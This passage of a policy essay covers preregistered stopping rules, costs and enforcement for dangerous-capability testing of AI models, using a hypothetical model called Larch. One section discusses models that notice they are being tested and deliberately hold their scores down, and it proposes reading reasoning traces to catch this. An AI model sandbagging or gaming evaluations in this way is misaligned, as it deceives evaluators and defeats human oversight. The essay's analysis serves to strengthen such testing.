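| 10 | 49.9 | 17.4 |
| 15 | 59.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 64.3 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 66.9 | 2.7 |

Testers stop on day 25 with a score of about 67%, and Larch has crossed the threshold. If they had stopped after ten days, they would have wrongly cleared the model.

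The rule also gives slower models more time. The model described earlier, which reaches 50% on day ten but is heading for 100%, would gain more than 3 points every five days until day 35, so testers would continue to day 40 and record about 94%. With a fixed window of 20 days, they would have stopped at 75%.

With unlimited time, Larch would have gained another 3 points and the slower model another 6. If Larch's threshold had been 68%, testers would have stopped just short of it and wrongly cleared the model. The plan therefore needs a margin as well as a stopping rule, and the right margin depends on how scores would rise with more testing time, which nobody knows beforehand.

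Noise can make testers stop too soon. With one attempt at each task, the measured gain between two checks would have a standard error of 5.8 points. Larch's true score rises 9.3 points between days 10 and 15, but about 14% of the time the measured gain would be less than 3 points, and testers would stop at a true score of 59%, just under the threshold. With ten attempts at each task, the chance of this falls below one in a thousand.

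A score can also reach a real plateau, staying flat until someone tries a different harness, and more attempts would not help with that. The plan could require two flat checks in a row, with a new harness before the second. On Larch's curve, that would take five more days and add 1.4 points to the score.

Statisticians have already adapted stopping rules from medicine for AI tests, but those rules solve a different problem, which is how many questions to ask. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes several, with calculations that correct for repeated looks at the data. One rule stops the test once the score is confidently above or below a threshold. Another stops it when more questions would barely improve the score's precision, which saved 44% of the testing on a leaderboard of 206 models. Applied to Larch on day five, this second rule could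 make the 32.5% score very precise, but it would not address the choice of day five.

The plan also has to cover what happens when the model gives up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examined AI agents attacking V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Agents that kept working after first declaring themselves finished achieved further verified results, although the gains shrank. Progress was slower when an agent had described the task as impossible in its own summary, perhaps because those tasks were harder. The experiments covered only two models, but they are enough to show that an agent's decision to stop is a poor reason to end a run. A plan could require testers to restart the agent a fixed number of times.

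### Weak plans and idle testers

A developer that wants a low score can write a bad plan and follow it perfectly. It would only need to change one number in the stopping rule. If Larch's testers could stop once five more days added less than 10 points, they would finish on day 15 with 59.3%, narrowly under the threshold. If the limit were 20 points, they would finish on day 10 with 50%. Both plans include a minimum effort and a stopping rule, so both would seem reasonable in a summary.

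The best reply is that a bad plan is now on file with a date, so the outside body can reject it and critics can compare it with rivals' plans. The body could also require a trial of the plan on an older model whose best score is known. If the planned effort gets that model to only two thirds of that score, the plan is too weak.

Idle testers are harder to deal with, because five days without work add no points and so help them meet the stopping rule. If Larch's testers work for five days and then rerun the same prompt for five more, they meet the ten-day minimum and stop at 32.5%. Karnofsky fears that rigid rules will lead to this kind of compliance in letter only.

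A testing plan cannot guarantee that testers try hard. One remedy is to give outside evaluators the finished harness and five working days to beat the developer's score. If they raise it by 3 points or more, testing resumes. On Larch's curve, they would raise the idle testers' score from 32.5% to 50%, which would expose the problem. This works only if the outsiders are at least as skilled as the developer's staff, and it would not reveal a technique that both groups have missed.

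### Models that recognise a test

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that AI models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being tested (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A fixed schedule could make the consequences worse. If a model deliberately held its score at 40%, the five-day checks would show no improvement, and testers would stop on day ten, believing they had found its limit.

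Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. A plan could require testers to read a sample of these traces at every check and report "no result" if the model seems to be holding back. But the traces can be hard to interpret. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model scored almost perfectly but often suspected it was being tested.

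The objection remains largely unanswered. A fixed schedule can stop people from choosing a convenient score, but it can't show whether the model deliberately underperformed. The alternatives wouldn't help either, because a model can underperform just as easily in a test without a schedule.

### Releases every few weeks, and urgent fixes

Larch's 25 days of elicitation take five weeks, so a company that releases a major model every few weeks would always have at least one in testing. A plan written for one model also might not suit the next.

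A testing plan can cover models that haven't been released yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies how the choice of model and settings can produce a wanted result. It registered its datasets, 11 configurations, scoring and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026, then applied the same protocol to six models released afterwards, from Grok 4.20 to Claude Opus 4.8. It treated only the first model as a formal test of its prediction and the other five as exploratory.

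That study ran fixed settings and did not search for the best harness. The search is the slow part, and a developer can save time by starting from the last model's harness. If this saves Larch's testers 15 days of work, they reach 67% by the end of the ten-day minimum. It saves no time if the new model needs a very different harness, which testers learn only after they begin.

Urgent fixes are easier to accommodate. Suppose the developer finds a jailbreak a day before launch and must retrain the model to resist it. Waiting for a retest would leave users with the weaker version. The plan could let the developer release the fix at once if it logs the change and retests the model within ten working days. The European Commission's rule for changed models already partly separates these cases. A company could label an ordinary upgrade an urgent fix, but the log would record how often it did so,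 and the retest would measure how much the score rose.

### Keeping the plan secret

A public plan could reveal a launch date to competitors or expose dangerous test questions. If the questions leaked into training data, the test would also become invalid.

The outside body can keep the plan secret. The developer would publish only a fingerprint computed from the plan's text, like the one annawang proposed for model weights, so that anyone who later sees the plan can check that it hasn't changed. But a company could publish fingerprints of five different plans and later reveal only the one that suits its results. To prevent this, a single body would have to number the plans and accept only one per model at a time.

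Developers may also want to keep parts of the final report secret. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party that vouches for them in the report. Dates, checkpoint labels and counts of dropped runs reveal nothing about how to make a weapon, so a developer would need a commercial reason to withhold them. A developer can therefore reasonably seal parts of its plan, but secrecy is a poor reason to have no plan.

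### Paying for it and finding the people

Larch's five checks require 5,000 runs. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the runs cost $500,000 if each uses 10 million tokens and $5 million if each uses 100 million. Staff time, earlier checkpoints and retests cost extra.

Stopping rules for repeated attempts could reduce the bill. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from UK AISI that keeps every question in the test but stops repeating each one once the estimate is precise enough. It needed 57–97% fewer trials across nine experiments, and 59–84% fewer where answers were either right or wrong. If the savings on right-or-wrong tests carried over to Larch, the cheaper version would cost between $80,000 and $205,000. Stopping early changed scores by 0.6 points on average, but the largest change was 2.2 points, which would matter for a rule based on gains of 3 points.

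Stopping early is riskiest when the model rarely succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of completing a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, yet a patient attacker could make hundreds of attempts. Pilditch's tool requires much more evidence before stopping when the success rate is below 1%. None of the nine experiments had a rate that low, though separate tests covered such rates.

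Creating new test tasks may cost more than running the tests. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, which a frontier developer could afford but most of the organisations that test its models could not.

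Outside testers also need enough access to carry out the plan. Axios reports that they often share one connection with other groups and quickly reach its usage limit. A guarantee of 25 days is of little use if that limit allows only a few hundred runs, so the plan should also guarantee a minimum number of runs.

Evaluators are in shorter supply than funding. METR lists nine reports on its model evaluations for 2025 and only two so far for 2026. However, the list leaves out METR's findings in Anthropic's system cards, and much of METR's staff time has gone into company-wide assessments. Under the European Commission's Code, a company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one if it allows for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken outside testing but not stop releases.

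But much of the work doesn't need an expert. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automating the registration of research plans, and software could also check that a test plan is complete, record its date and compare it with the final report. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards and a dedicated contact person at each company to cut the time spent negotiating access. Experts could then audit a random sample of plans. If they audited one in five and always caught a breach, a company that broke its plan for ten models in a row would have an 11% chance of escaping detection. Judging whether a harness is any good would still require the few people who can build a better one.

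### Promise, contract or law

A voluntary promise is the quickest way to start. Developers could adopt Larch's schedule tomorrow and change the numbers as they learned what worked. They could also drop it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their computing triggers. Medical journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but a developer publishes its own system card, so no outside publisher can refuse it.

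A contract between a developer and an evaluator could fix the checkpoint, the test dates and the number of runs, and let the evaluator publish any breach. This would improve on the agreements that gave OpenAI and Anthropic a say over METR's text. But the evaluator would have to enforce the contract against a company whose next model it hopes to test. Because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios. A large customer, an insurer or a government buying AI services would have more leverage, since the developer needs something from them. A company could still decline to sign, and the public might never learn the contract's terms.

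A legal duty could bind every large developer, and Europe is closest to having one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that follow the Code must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore ask why a company tested one checkpoint and not another without any new law.

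The European Commission's Code also gives some evaluators better protection than METR's contracts did. For testing after release, it bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally bars them from delaying the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Extending those protections to testing before release would remove part of the pressure that Chan describes.

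Laws are slow to amend, so a statute that required exactly 25 days and a 3-point rule could be obsolete before it took effect. Legislators could instead require a dated plan, a full list of tests and a log of departures from the plan, and leave the numbers to each plan. American states could build on their existing laws in the same way. IAPS has already written a guide to reporting on internal models, intended to meet the requirements of California, New York and the European Code with one document. A single test plan could also be written to meet all three.

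Somebody would still have to enforce such a law, and the FDA had failed to do that when trial results were missing. AI regulators would have far fewer companies to watch, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers". They could compare every plan with its report if they hired people who knew what to look for.
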